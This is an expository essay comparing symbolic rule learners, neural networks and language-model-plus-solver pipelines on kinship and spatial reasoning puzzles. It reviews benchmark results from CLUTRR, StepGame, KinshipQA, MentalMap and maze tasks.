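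FOIL starts with no conditions, so the rule covers every pair of people in the training data for that relation. Some pairs are positive (A really is B's mother) and the rest are negative. FOIL then adds the condition with the highest gain:

gain = *p* × (log₂(1/*f*) − log₂(1/*f*′))

Here *f* is the fraction of covered pairs that are positive before the condition is added, *f*′ is the fraction afterward, and *p* is the number of positive pairs that satisfy the condition. A good condition keeps many positive pairs and removes most of the negative ones.

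Quinlan does not print the kinship rules, but the formula is easy to apply to "mother". Twelve people in the two trees have a mother. Pairing each of them with all 24 candidates gives 288 pairs, of which 12 are positive. Here are two possible first conditions:

| Condition | Positive pairs left | Negative pairs left | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is A's son | 6 | 6 | 21.5 |
| A is somebody's wife | 12 | 108 | 15.2 |

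The first one wins. The six negative pairs it leaves are fathers and their sons, and adding the second condition removes them all:

> mother(A, B) ← son(B, A), wife(A, C)

In words, A is B's mother if B is A's son and A is someone's wife. FOIL then sets aside the six pairs this rule covers and searches for another rule to cover the daughters.

The rule works for every family in which all mothers are married. It needs the condition about a wife because none of the 12 relations directly indicates that someone is female. A rule for "sister" is harder to get right because every pair of siblings in the two trees is a boy and a girl. The single condition "B is A's brother" therefore picks out exactly the right pairs and gets the highest possible gain, but in the puzzle about Ana and Dora, where Ben is Carl's brother, it makes Carl Ben's sister.

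Quinlan describes the same tendency in another task, in which FOIL learned what an arch is from two arches and two other structures. Its definition didn't require the top piece to be a brick or a wedge, because it could tell the arches from the other structures without that condition. Testing on held-out facts from the same families can't expose such a rule, because the boy-and-girl pattern holds for those facts too.

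### 7 of 8 against 78 of 80

Hinton trained the network twice, from different random weights. It got all four held-out questions right the first time and three of the four the second. An answer counted as correct only if the output was above 0.5 for every right person and below 0.5 for everyone else, so the network was very unlikely to get a question right by chance.

The result also rules out one simple shortcut, associating each person directly with the answers that often go with them. In training, the person in a held-out question had appeared with other answers but never with the correct one, so these associations would have favored wrong answers.

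Quinlan ran FOIL 20 times, holding out a different random set of four questions each time, and it got 78 of the 80 right. That is 97.5%, compared with 87.5% for the network, but the network gave only eight answers, far too few to establish a difference. A solver that is right 97.5% of the time would still miss at least one of eight questions about 18% of the time, and one more correct answer would have given the network the higher score. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) reports that the network's eight answers were to the same four questions, asked twice.

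Later evidence does suggest that the network was weaker than FOIL. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) report in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* that it and a similar network typically made one or two errors even with only four cases held out. Their own method represents each person as a vector and each relation as a matrix, and multiplies the two to get a point near the vector of the answer. It made no errors with 12 cases held out, even when these included both of Colin's aunts. FOIL's lead over one network in 1990 is therefore weak evidence about neural methods in general. Mooney and colleagues (1989) had found in *An Experimental Comparison of Symbolic and Connectionist Learning Algorithms* that an earlier rule-based learner and two neural methods were about equally accurate on new examples from several large datasets of other kinds.

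Held-out facts are also an easier test than they seem, because most follow from a single other fact. If "Colin's sister is Charlotte" is missing, the training data will usually still include "Charlotte's brother is Colin". FOIL can learn a rule that reverses the relation. The network has no direct way to do this, because it uses one unit for Colin as the subject of a question and another for Colin as an answer, with no information that both represent the same boy.

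The two approaches are also prone to different errors. In a follow-up paper, *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton report that almost all of their method's errors on a larger tree were of one kind. The method seemed to count any son of a person's parents as that person's brother, so a man could be his own brother. FOIL can add the condition that the two people are different, if the examples show that it is needed.

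### People who were not in the training data

If Colin married a woman called Jane, Hinton's network would have no unit for her. A programmer could add one, but its connections would have random weights, so Jane would get an arbitrary nationality, generation and branch of the family. Marcus points out that more training on the other 24 people would not help. Backpropagation changes a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from, so the connections from Jane's unit do not change while it is off.

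Marcus demonstrated the problem with a network that learned to copy strings of ten binary digits. In training, the last digit was always 0. When tested on a string of ten 1s, the network copied the first nine and ended with a 0. That is a reasonable conclusion from its training data, but when Marcus informally gave adults a shorter version of the task, they consistently copied the last 1 too.

Hinton had recognized part of this difficulty. He wrote that if the network has enough information about a new person to represent her as old, its micro-inferences will lead it to predict that her husband is old too, but that a random representation "will not do". The inference therefore works only if the new person is first given a suitable representation.

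Paccanaro and Hinton's later method can place a new person in a family tree after a little extra training. They trained the system on a real family tree of 49 people, leaving out all 14 facts about one man. They then added one fact, the name of his wife, and trained further, and the system placed him correctly. When the added fact instead named one of his nephews, the system made five errors, because an uncle can be a brother of either parent or the husband of a parent's sister.

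FOIL's rules apply to Jane without further training, since A and B can stand for her as well as for Penelope. But because FOIL does not read sentences, someone has to supply the facts about Jane in the form "wife(Jane, Colin)", and a separate program has to store them and apply the rules.

Hinton now presents his network as the ancestor of today's language models, which are described as "descendants of this tiny model" in the abstract of the University of Bristol's 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. The training tasks are similar. Given "Colin" and "aunt", the small network predicts the word that completes the statement, much as a language model predicts the next word piece.

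A relational puzzle still requires a language model to represent people who first appear in the text, without any change to its weights. Neither Hinton's network nor FOIL had to do this. A language model has one advantage over Hinton's network, which is that it can take any name as input, because even an unfamiliar name splits into familiar word pieces. But the pieces of "Dora" don't indicate who her father is, so the model has to connect that fact to her name as it reads.

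## Language models that translate puzzles for a symbolic solver

FOIL's rules work for any family, but someone first has to write the family's relationships as formal facts. Several groups have since used a language model to do this. The model turns each sentence of the puzzle into a fact, and a separate program, the symbolic solver, derives the answer from the facts by stated rules. A researcher can then inspect the facts to see whether a wrong answer comes from misreading the text or from combining the relations incorrectly.

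### From three sentences to "grandmother"

Yang and colleagues used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as the translator. Their prompt contains a few example stories with the matching facts, followed by the new story. For the puzzle about Ana and Dora, GPT-3 should write:

> mother(Ben, Ana)
> brother(Carl, Ben)
> father(Dora, Carl)

The names are in the opposite order from FOIL's rules, so mother(Ben, Ana) means that Ben's mother is Ana. The solver then applies a fixed list of family rules, of which this puzzle needs seven:

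| Rule | Fact it adds |
|---|---|
| parent(A, B) ← mother(A, B) | parent(Ben, Ana) |
| female(B) ← mother(A, B) | female(Ana) |
| parent(A, B) ← father(A, B) | parent(Dora, Carl) |
| sibling(A, B) ← brother(A, B) | sibling(Carl, Ben) |
| parent(A, B) ← sibling(A, C), parent(C, B) | parent(Carl, Ana) |
| grandparent(A, B) ← parent(A, C), parent(C, B) | grandparent(Dora, Ana) |
| grandmother(A, B) ← grandparent(A, B), female(B) | grandmother(Dora, Ana) |

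In effect, the solver applies every rule to every fact until nothing new appears, rather than searching for this particular route, so it also derives uncle(Dora, Ben) and many other relations nobody asked about. The model and solver together have a world model in the sense used here, since the list of facts represents all four people and their links, and the answer comes from it. But the list is in the solver's memory, and a programmer wrote the rules that fill it.

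Those rules also settle some doubtful cases in kinship puzzles. Yang and colleagues wrote them in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a rule can leave alternatives open. One rule allows a child's uncle to be either the parent's sibling or sibling-in-law, whereas CLUTRR's table allows only a sibling. Another counts a spouse's child as one's own, so it doesn't distinguish stepchildren from other children. Yang and colleagues use a second prompt to get each person's gender from GPT-3, which may have to guess it from the name.

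### GPT-3 with and without the solver

On StepGame, the solver made a very large difference. The figures are percentages of correct answers, for stories with distracting facts:

| Links in the story | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, direct answer | 55 | 37 | 25 | 30 | 32 |
| GPT-3, written reasoning | 61 | 45 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| GPT-3 and solver | 92.6 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 93.8 | 92.9 |

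The figures in the first two rows are based on only 100 stories per length, so they could easily be off by several points. They also come from a newer version of GPT-3 than the last row, which gave the model without the solver a slight advantage.

All but one of the remaining apparent errors that Yang and colleagues checked came from wrong labels in StepGame. In the exception, GPT-3 misread a sentence that placed H between 2 and 3 on a clock face with E at the center, and wrote "right" when it should have written "above and to the right".

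This near-perfect translation depended on the prompt and the size of the model. GPT-3 could not learn clock positions from examples, so the prompt had to state that 12 means above, 3 means right and so on. With a smaller version of GPT-3 as translator, the same solver scored between 39% and 62% on stories of one to five links.

Crowdworkers' family stories are harder to read than StepGame's templates. On 400 newly generated CLUTRR stories, all with three-hop chains, the pipeline matched 363 labels. Yang and colleagues traced 21 of the other 37 to GPT-3's translation:

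- Six involved a person without a name. From "Watt and Celestine asked their mother", GPT-3 made Celestine the mother.
- Five were missing facts.
- Four used the wrong relation or a word that the solver did not have. GPT-3 translated a sentence about a married couple as married(Leila, Enoch), but the rules only recognize "spouse", "husband" and "wife".
- Three came from confusion over whom a pronoun referred to.
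- Three had the names in the wrong order. Two of these sentences lacked a final period, and GPT-3 translated them correctly once it was added.

Some of these errors are hardly failures of understanding. "Married" is a fair reading, and Yang and colleagues expected one more line in the prompt to fix the error. They did not report how GPT-3 does on the CLUTRR stories without a solver, so the result measures how well GPT-3 reads them but not how much the solver added.

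A small robot-planning test in the same paper separates the two skills more sharply. The task was to move colored blocks between stacks and bowls until they matched a target arrangement. GPT-3 alone solved none of the 40 problems. But it translated every arrangement correctly, and when a solver did the planning, all 40 plans were correct.

### Reading, finding the path and combining

Some of GPT-3's wrong answers when it worked alone may have come from misreading the facts rather than failing to combine them. The pipeline made reading easier. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-3 the StepGame sentences one at a time, because it always dropped or garbled some facts when it had to translate a whole story. When GPT-3 answered alone, it had to take in the whole story at once, and a long story has about 20 sentences.

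Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues (2024) largely close this gap for later models in *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models*. Their program, Path-of-Thoughts, prompts the model to extract all the relations in a story in a single call. GPT-4 Turbo extracted every relation correctly in 95.9% of 1,000 test stories, each 20 sentences long. The same model answered 32.8% of StepGame's ten-link questions correctly on its own, and 85.6% when a solver worked from the relations it had extracted.

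A later version of the paper includes GPT-5, which can spend more or less effort on reasoning before it answers:

| | StepGame, ten links: alone | with solver | CLUTRR: alone | with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.7 | 86.3 | 45.5 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.8 | 87.8 | 47.9 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 27.5 | 87.8 | 28.6 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 81.4 | 87.8 | 73.2 | 72.3 |

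The two GPT-5 rows are the most informative. On StepGame, extra effort raised GPT-5's score on its own by 54 points but did not improve the pipeline's score. GPT-5 evidently read the stories just as well at minimal effort and used the extra effort to combine what it had read. On CLUTRR, the pipeline gained seven points, so more effort probably does help GPT-5 read natural stories. The solver scores on StepGame all stop just below 88%, most likely because about a tenth of the labels are wrong.

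GPT-5 at medium effort did well on both datasets without a solver, so unfamiliar conventions can't be the main reason for its low scores at minimal effort. Still, a solver contains the dataset's conventions as well as a method of reasoning, and part of any solver's gain on CLUTRR may come from settling doubtful cases, as the results of Jwa and colleagues suggested.

After reading the facts and before combining them, a system must find the chain that links the two people or objects in the question. Zhang and colleagues tested this step by varying what GPT-4o received. On ten-link stories, GPT-4o answered 38.8% correctly when given the extracted relations without a marked path, and 48.7% when a search program also picked out the path. A solver given the same path answered 86.3% correctly. Finding the path therefore accounts for some of the difficulty, and combining the steps along it accounts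 for much more. On CLUTRR, the corresponding figures were 50.7%, 61.9% and 67.7%, so finding the path mattered more than combining the steps.

The comparison slightly favors the pipeline, which can follow several paths to several answers and gets credit if any of them is right. But a pipeline can also score badly even when the model reads the story well. When Zhang and colleagues ran the design of Yang and colleagues on CLUTRR with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort, it scored 2.3%, while their own pipeline scored 65.4% with the same model and stories. The difference has to come from the prompts, the rules, or the way the programs handle contradictory facts. A pipeline's failure is therefore poor evidence that a model can't read the facts, although a large gain from a solver is good evidence that it can.

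### When the text leaves the family open

The solvers described so far derive only what follows from the facts, but people also make guesses. If Charlie has two children, Avery and Blake, and a grandchild, Dana, these facts don't determine which of the two is Dana's parent. But people who then hear that Blake has two children will think Blake is the more likely parent.

*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) replaces the list of rules with a short program that generates random families. Each person gets a name and a gender, and has a 50% chance of having a partner. A couple has up to three children, with smaller numbers more likely. The program repeats this for each child, for up to three generations. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, translates each sentence of the text into a condition on the family. A sampler then generates families, discards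 those that violate a condition, and counts how often the answer to the question is yes among the rest.

In their example, the question is which of Charlie's kids is Dana's parent. After the statement "Blake has two kids", the program gives Blake a probability of more than 80%. The rest is split between Avery and a possible third sibling whom the text never mentions.

A rough calculation shows where such a number comes from, assuming that Avery and Blake are Charlie's only children and that Dana is equally likely to be any of the grandchildren. Half the people in the program stay single, and about half of all couples have no children, so Avery is childless about three times in four. When Avery is childless, Dana must be Blake's child. Otherwise, Dana may still be one of Blake's two children. The probability that Blake is Dana's parent is therefore about 90%, though the possible third sibling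 lowers it.

The next piece of information, that Dana is an only child, reduces Blake's probability to zero. Both of Blake's children have a sibling, so the new condition rules out every family in which Dana is one of them. The prompt did not define "only child", so Codex had to work out how to express it using the functions it had been given.

A purely deductive solver can make the second inference but not the first. It could list the families that fit the text, as answer set programming does, but it has no way to rank them. Here the text raises and lowers the probabilities of whole families, and a conclusion is certain in the special case where it holds in every family that still fits the text. This is closer to how a careful reader handles an ambiguous story than assigning a single label, as CLUTRR does.

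However, the probabilities are reliable only if the invented families are realistic. Someone who thinks most adults have children would be less confident about Blake. Couples in the program never separate, so it can't represent a stepmother. Wong and colleagues present worked examples but no benchmark results, so their method's accuracy can't be compared with that of Yang and colleagues' method.

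They treat spatial scenes the same way. A program generates scenes of random mugs, cans and bowls in four colors on a table, and sentences such as "there are at least two green cans" rule out some of the scenes. A graphics program can draw the rest. Another version adds a physics simulator that predicts how objects will move, which brings the system closer to the kind of world model LeCun has in mind.

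### Rules from two-hop stories, applied to ten

Chen and Ma (2026), in *Reason Popper-ly*, try to extract the rules from a language model's written reasoning instead of writing them by hand. They ask the model to solve 200 two-hop CLUTRR stories and to mark each step as stated in the story or inferred from earlier steps. An inferred step such as "Carl's brother is Ben and Ben's mother is Ana, so Carl's mother is Ana" yields the candidate rule that the mother of a person's brother is also that person's mother. Candidates from correct solutions serve as positive examples, and those from incorrect solutions as negative ones. Popper, a newer rule learner of the same general kind as FOIL, then looks for a set of rules that fits these examples.

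Chen and Ma then check the result against CLUTRR's own composition table and add any missing entries. Because the final table is not purely learned, their experiment is better evidence about what a correct table can do than about whether one can be learned.

They use the table in two ways. One is the usual pipeline, in which the model extracts facts and a program combines them. In the other, the model reasons in writing and a checker compares each inferred step with the table. When a step breaks a rule, the checker corrects it, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue from there. Chen and Ma tested both on chains of up to ten hops, with two frontier models of early 2026 and three small ones. These are the percentages for GPT-5.4:

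| Hops | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning alone | 89.2 | 78.1 | 68.2 | 59.9 |
| Facts passed to a solver | 92.9 | 80.4 | 71.8 | 69.5 |
| Reasoning with repairs | 92.6 | 85.3 | 79.6 | 75.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern, scoring 56.9%, 66.8% and 71.4% on the longest chains. For Qwen-3.5, a 4-billion-parameter model, the repairs more than tripled the score on those chains, from 19.1% to 61.9%.

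Chen and Ma plausibly attribute the solver's decline on long chains to accumulated reading errors. If a model misreads each stated relation 4% of the time, it reads all nine relations of a nine-hop story correctly only 69% of the time, and a solver that treats every fact as correct can't do much better than that. Repairs keep more of the model's own work, but for the two frontier models, their lead over the solver on long chains is within the variation between test runs. The lead is much clearer for the small models.

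Some of the gain from repairs may again come from showing the model CLUTRR's conventions rather than from better reasoning. Each correction gives the model the answer from the benchmark's table, even when the model's own step was defensible. To test this, one could put the table in the model's prompt and measure how much of the gain from repairs remains.

The checker also records the type of each mistake. Small models most often combined two relations into the wrong third one. Frontier models seldom did this, and about three quarters of their errors came from failing to reverse a relation. For example, a story might say that Carl is Ben's brother and Dora's father, and ask who Dora is to Ben. The model has to turn "Carl is Dora's father" into "Dora is Carl's daughter" before it can combine brother and daughter to get niece. If it skips that step, it combines brother and father and gets "father".

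These errors make reading and combining facts harder to separate than a pipeline suggests. Yang and colleagues count a reading error if GPT-3 swaps the names and writes father(Carl, Dora) for the solver, while Chen and Ma count a reasoning error if GPT-5.4 states the fact correctly and then uses it backwards. A model that reliably represents who is whose father should make neither mistake.

### A rule table learned from answers

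*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) replaces the solver with a small neural network that learns the rules. For each ordered pair of people, the network stores one bit for each of 20 kinship relations. The puzzle about Ana and Dora has four people, so there are 12 ordered pairs and 240 bits. The "mother" bit for the pair (Ben, Ana) is on if the network has established that Ana is Ben's mother.

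The network runs in loops. In each one, it looks at every pair through every possible third person:

1. At the start, three bits are on: (Ben, Ana) mother, (Carl, Ben) brother and (Dora, Carl) father.
2. The first loop joins neighboring facts. Through Ben, it finds that Carl's mother is Ana. Through Carl, it finds that Dora's uncle is Ben.
3. The second loop reaches the pair (Dora, Ana). Going through Ben leads nowhere, because the table has no entry for an uncle's mother. Going through Carl gives father, then mother, and the bit for "grandmother" turns on.

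The rules for combining two relations into a third are not built in; the network learns them from the answers to two-hop stories. When Mohsenvand supplied the correct facts in place of text, the network learned exactly the 62 rules of CLUTRR's table in each of six runs (there are more than 16 because male and female relations count separately). It then answered all 826 test stories of five to ten hops correctly. Its only errors were on nine short stories for which CLUTRR's rules give two different answers.

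Four earlier, unsuccessful versions learned extra rules, and one scored just 6.7%. Mohsenvand found the problem using the test stories, because the shorter stories meant for such checks did not reveal it. As with FOIL, rules that fit short examples can be wrong for others.

With real text, the reading step limited the system's accuracy. Mohsenvand used an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as the reader. It named 88.6% of the stated relations correctly, but it also named a relation for 31% of the pairs that the story did not relate. One false bit soon produces others, and the combined system answered only 34.6% of the stories correctly, about the same as the model alone when it wrote out its reasoning (33.3%).

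The remedy was to attach to each relation the probability that the reader gave it. The network multiplies these probabilities along a derivation and picks the answer with the highest product. A derivation from three relations at 90% each scores 0.73, which beats one that depends on a single false relation at 40%. This raised accuracy to 56.5%, and training a small additional reader on the stories' answers raised it to 64.6%.

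GPT-5 alone still does better, scoring 73.2% on the same test stories according to Zhang and colleagues. But GPT-5 is far better at reading the stories than Qwen2.5-7B, and the network is almost always right when it receives the correct facts. Mohsenvand concludes that reading, not chaining, limits the result.

Another of Mohsenvand's experiments separates the two on a much larger scale. It asks whether one person is an ancestor of another, given up to 1,000 sentences such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker". Qwen2.5-7B judged the direction of 24,190 out of 24,192 test sentences correctly, but its own yes-or-no answers were at chance for contexts of 64 or more sentences. The network, trained on contexts of at most 16 sentences, answered every test question correctly, even at 1,000 sentences. A separate procedure helped it by matching the names and pooling the model's readings of sentences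 with the same wording. Without the pooling, the network still got 99.0% at 1,000 sentences.

### Equal scores, different methods

On CLUTRR, GPT-5 at medium effort scores 73.2% without a solver and 72.3% with one. These similar scores are not enough to show that GPT-5 does internally what the pipeline does explicitly, because the two systems may get different stories right. Both may also be close to the highest score that the dataset's doubtful labels allow, which would hide any difference between them.

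Systems that agree on every answer can work in different ways. Most of the networks that Mohsenvand trained on the ancestor task joined longer and longer stretches of the family, roughly doubling the length they could cover with each loop. One network moved along the chain step by step and needed two loops per sentence. Given enough loops, it answered all of 3,000 random test contexts correctly, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished it from the others. When limited to the number of loops the others needed, it failed on chains of only four sentences.

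A pipeline can also reach right answers from wrong facts. The additional reader that raised Mohsenvand's CLUTRR score named 76.5% to 79.1% of the stated relations correctly, compared with 88.6% for the original model. It had learned to use some relation names with meanings of its own, which the rule table happened to combine into the correct answer. Anyone who judged the system only by its answers would have thought that it was representing the family more accurately. A researcher can discover this in a pipeline by reading the list of facts, but a language model working alone has no such list to check.

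### Who put the answer in?

Skeptics can object that a programmer wrote the rule for grandmothers, so the solver contained the answer before the language model read the puzzle. On this view, the pipeline's high scores reflect the programmer's work and provide little evidence about language models.

The rules don't mention Ana or Dora, however. They apply to any family, so the language model still has to read each puzzle correctly. Yang and colleagues used the same few rules about positions for StepGame, for bAbI and for a third dataset in which an agent moves around a grid. Because the rules stay fixed, any change in the pipeline's score when a different model is used reflects how well that model reads the puzzles. The objection is right that a pipeline's success provides no evidence that the language model can combine relations, and comparison with the model alone often suggests that it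 can't.

Mohsenvand's network weakens the objection further, because nobody wrote its 62 rules. Chen and Ma's table weakens it much less, because they completed it from the benchmark's own table. But even Mohsenvand decided in advance that the network would store relations between pairs of people and combine them through a third person, which is most of what a family tree is. The network had to learn that a father's mother is a grandmother, but it didn't have to learn that relations can be chained.

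Writing rules by hand is also not always practical. Zhang and colleagues collected 73 puzzles about Chinese kinship, which has more than 500 terms, some depending on who is older. They considered the rules too complicated to write, so they tested only language models. GPT-4o answered 67.1% correctly by itself and 71.2% when a program picked out the path. Without a solver for comparison, they could not tell how many of its remaining errors came from reading the stories and how many from combining the relations.

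## Where models fail as puzzles get harder, and what written reasoning changes

A language model's mistakes can give clues to its method, even though a model working alone leaves no list of facts to inspect. A system that builds one picture of a family and reads every answer from it should struggle with large or ambiguous families, because those pictures are hard to build. Once it has the picture, a question about a great-aunt should be little harder than one about a brother. A system that applies a rule at each link in a chain of relatives should instead struggle with long chains. Once it has found the right chain, the other people in the text should hardly matter.

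### One layout or two

Psychologists used this kind of evidence in the 1980s to study how people reason. Johnson-Laird (1988), in *Reasoning by rule or model?*, describes an experiment that he ran with Ruth Byrne. Eighteen adults read about objects on a table and worked out where the knife was in relation to the fork. One description, slightly reworded, was:

> The jug is right of the cup, and the plate is left of the cup. The knife lies in front of the plate, and the fork in front of the jug.

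In the only layout that fits, the back row is plate, cup, jug, with the knife in front of the plate and the fork in front of the jug, so the knife is left of the fork. If the text instead puts the plate left of the jug, the plate could be on either side of the cup, but the knife is still left of the fork in both layouts. If the fork then moves in front of the cup, the two layouts give opposite answers, so the correct response is that nothing follows.

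| Plate | Fork | Layouts | Correct answer | People who got it right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left of the cup | in front of the jug | 1 | knife is left of fork | 70% |
| left of the jug | in front of the jug | 2 | knife is left of fork | 46% |
| left of the jug | in front of the cup | 2 | nothing follows | 8% |

The results favored the idea that people build layouts over the idea that they apply rules. If people build layouts, a problem with one possible layout should be easier than a problem with two layouts and the same answer, because there is only one to build. Rules would make the one-layout problem harder. A suitable rule would be that if the plate is left of the jug, anything in front of the plate is left of anything in front of the jug. In the two-layout problem, the text says that the plate is left of the jug, so this rule applies at once. In the one-layout problem, the text relates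 both objects to the cup, so people first have to work out that the plate is left of the jug.

Someone who built only one layout would have got the 46% problem right, whichever layout it was. The ambiguity evidently made the problem harder for people even though it didn't change the answer. On the 8% problem, building only one layout gives a definite but wrong answer.

Johnson-Laird granted that someone might devise a rule theory to fit these results. Van Der Henst (2002) defended rule theories in *Mental Model Theory versus the Inference Rule Approach in relational reasoning*, arguing that critics had misjudged what such theories predict. A rule-based procedure can also handle ambiguous positions, and the extra work this takes should make those problems harder for it too.

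The layout theory also turned out to be incomplete, because difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of possible layouts. *The mental model theory of spatial reasoning re-examined* reused Byrne and Johnson-Laird's 1989 design and put the sentence that causes the ambiguity either first or last. Both versions allowed two layouts, but people found the problem easier when that sentence came last. Similarly, when a language model's errors count against one procedure, they may still fit a modified version of it.

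### When "father" means more than one man

On CLUTRR, even GPT-5.4 made more mistakes as the kinship chains got longer. We would expect this from a system that applies a rule at each link and risks an error each time, but longer stories also name more people and contain more text, which could also cause mistakes.

In *Kinship Data Benchmark for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) found that the kind of rule can matter more than the number of links. Their generator, KinshipQA, starts with four people and simulates 50 years of marriages and births, producing a population of 60 to 70. The marriages follow one of seven kinship systems that anthropologists have described. In the Iroquois system, for example, people may marry a child of their mother's brother but not of their mother's sister. For each question, the program writes out only the facts needed for the answer, in sentences such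 as "Alice is the mother of Bob", so the model doesn't have to filter out irrelevant ones.

The systems also name relatives differently. In the Hawaiian system, a father's brother is also a "father". The Crow system extends "father" to a father's sister's son. In the Omaha system, a mother's brother and his son share a term, so one word covers two generations. Two of the seven systems, the Sudanese and the Eskimo, do not regroup relatives in this way. "Eskimo" is anthropologists' traditional name for the system that resembles English usage.

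Sun and Kazakov tested six models on 3,134 questions. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Hops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eskimo and Sudanese | 93.0 | 98.8 | 97.6 | 86.7 |
| The five systems that regroup relatives | 87.2 | 83.6 | 68.5 | 86.1 |

If the length of the chain were the main obstacle, both rows would fall steadily. Instead, the five regrouping systems have their lowest score at three hops and recover at four. Sun and Kazakov explain that three-hop questions more often require the culture's own terms, while most four-hop questions ask about biological relations. They also compared questions on which a culture's term agrees with biology with those on which it doesn't:

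| System | Term agrees with biology | Term differs |
|---|---|---|
| Dravidian | 88.0 | 78.5 |
| Hawaiian | 90.2 | 72.4 |
| Iroquois | 88.7 | 68.5 |
| Crow | 91.4 | 60.9 |
| Omaha | 91.7 | 51.9 |

The models did worst on the two systems that use one term across generations. But the prompts contained only the family facts and the question, so a model that understood the family perfectly would still fail if it didn't already know how the Omaha system, for example, names relatives. Stating the naming rules in the prompt would separate errors about the terms from errors about the family, and it could make a large difference. GPT-5's agreement with CLUTRR's labels roughly doubled when Jwa and colleagues gave it that dataset's rules.

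### The room from another side

Changing the viewpoint is a good test of whether a model has an internal picture of a scene, because the text does not state any relations as seen from the new position. If a cup is left of a plate for someone on one side of a table, it is right of the plate for someone sitting opposite. A system that stores positions as coordinates can convert them all with the same rule for a given move. Moving to the opposite side changes (*x*, *y*) to (−*x*, −*y*), and a quarter turn to the right on the spot changes it to (−*y*, *x*).

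Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, included such questions in MentalMap, a set of tests based on 100 computer-generated homes. They described the homes in eight languages, from English and Spanish to Arabic and Thai, and tested 13 models at six levels. These are the English scores of three of the models, in percent:

| Level | Task | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
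|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Facts about single objects | 89.2 | 86.8 | 80.7 |
| 1 | Relations to a reference object | 82.7 | 87.6 | 98.9 |
| 2 | Combining several objects | 52.3 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| 3 | Changes of viewpoint | 26.4 | 14.7 | 28.7 |
| 4 | Updating the scene after events | 56.9 | 56.2 | 70.6 |
| 5 | Writing out a graph of the scene | 71.0 | 95.7 | 87.5 |

Pan and colleagues emphasize the drop at level 3, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score falls from about 89% to 23%. They report that no model scored half as well at level 3 as at level 0, excluding cases where the level 0 score was already very low. The drop is general, but their tables contain a few cases where the level 3 score is more than half the level 0 score. For example, Llama-3.1-8B in Korean scored 41% at level 0 and 29% at level 3.

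They describe it as a sudden break between recalling a scene and reasoning about it, but the table suggests that the decline starts earlier. All three models lost more points between levels 1 and 2 than between levels 2 and 3. Level 2 is the closest to an ordinary relational puzzle because it requires combining relations among several objects without changing the viewpoint.

The level 3 average also combines very different tasks. In English, GPT-4o got 77% on a yes-or-no question about rotation and 45% on converting a viewer's directions into fixed ones, but only 2% on working out directions after a rotation. Qwen2.5-7B answered the yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time in English and never in Japanese. If a model can read both languages and turns every description into the same kind of layout, its score should not depend so heavily on the language. Scores near zero are also odd, because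 random guesses would sometimes be right. Some models may have used a different convention for directions, or answered in a form that the scoring program rejected.

At level 5, the model builds a graph by listing the objects in the scene and linking each to whatever contains or supports it. GPT-4o scored 93% on this task in English. All 13 models were better at listing the objects than at linking them. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, scored 87% for objects and 53% for links. The graph resembles a written world model, but it does not record left, right or distance, so even a perfect one would not help with a change of viewpoint. This makes it less surprising that a model can do well at level 5 and badly at level 3.

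### People scored zero

Pan and colleagues also tested native speakers of the eight languages, at least three for each. Participants saw a description, a question and a space for the answer. They had no time limit but could not take notes, and a skipped question counted as wrong. They averaged 41% at level 4, with little difference between languages, and scored 0% at level 3 in all eight.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the drop reflects the limits of working memory when a scene is available only as text, and is not peculiar to language models. But the human result is questionable, because the level 3 sample included yes-or-no questions, and guessing should get some of those right. The sample may have had very few such questions, or flaws in the questions or scoring may have lowered the score. The sample was also deliberately weighted toward hard items, so the result does not show that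 models are better than people at changing viewpoint.

The pilot weakens the inference that a model with a low score has no internal layout of the scene. People can imagine a kitchen from the other side of the room, so if they score 0% on a test, a model's low score on it can't rule out a layout. The model may still lack one, and it may fail for a different reason than people do. A person may forget how a long description began, whereas a language model's hidden states for the last word can take in information from every earlier word.

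### One maze, two descriptions

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, kept the space the same and changed only how the text described it. They generated mazes from 5×5 to 9×9 squares, 50 of each size, and wrote each one in two ways. One was a list of connected squares, such as (0,0) and (0,1). The other was a grid of characters, with one symbol for walls and another for open squares. Four models had to give the shortest route between opposite corners. On the 5×5 mazes, they got these percentages right:

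| | List: direct answer | List: written reasoning | Grid: direct answer | Grid: written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 86 | 34 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 78 | 0 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14 | 74 | 16 | 30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32 | 30 | 32 | 32 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on methods tied to one format and lack a general understanding of the maze. In the table, none of the models did better with the list when they answered directly, and Gemini did much worse with it. With written reasoning, three of the four models did better with the list.

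Given a list of connections, the model can write down the squares connected to the start, then the squares connected to those, and so on until it reaches the goal. Gemini did this when Li and colleagues asked it to compare distances in the mazes. Each step is a look-up, so the search needs no picture of the maze. With the grid, the model must first work out from rows and columns which squares are neighbors. People would probably prefer the grid, where they can see the route. The models' preference for the list therefore suggests that they are more likely to be following links than consulting a picture.

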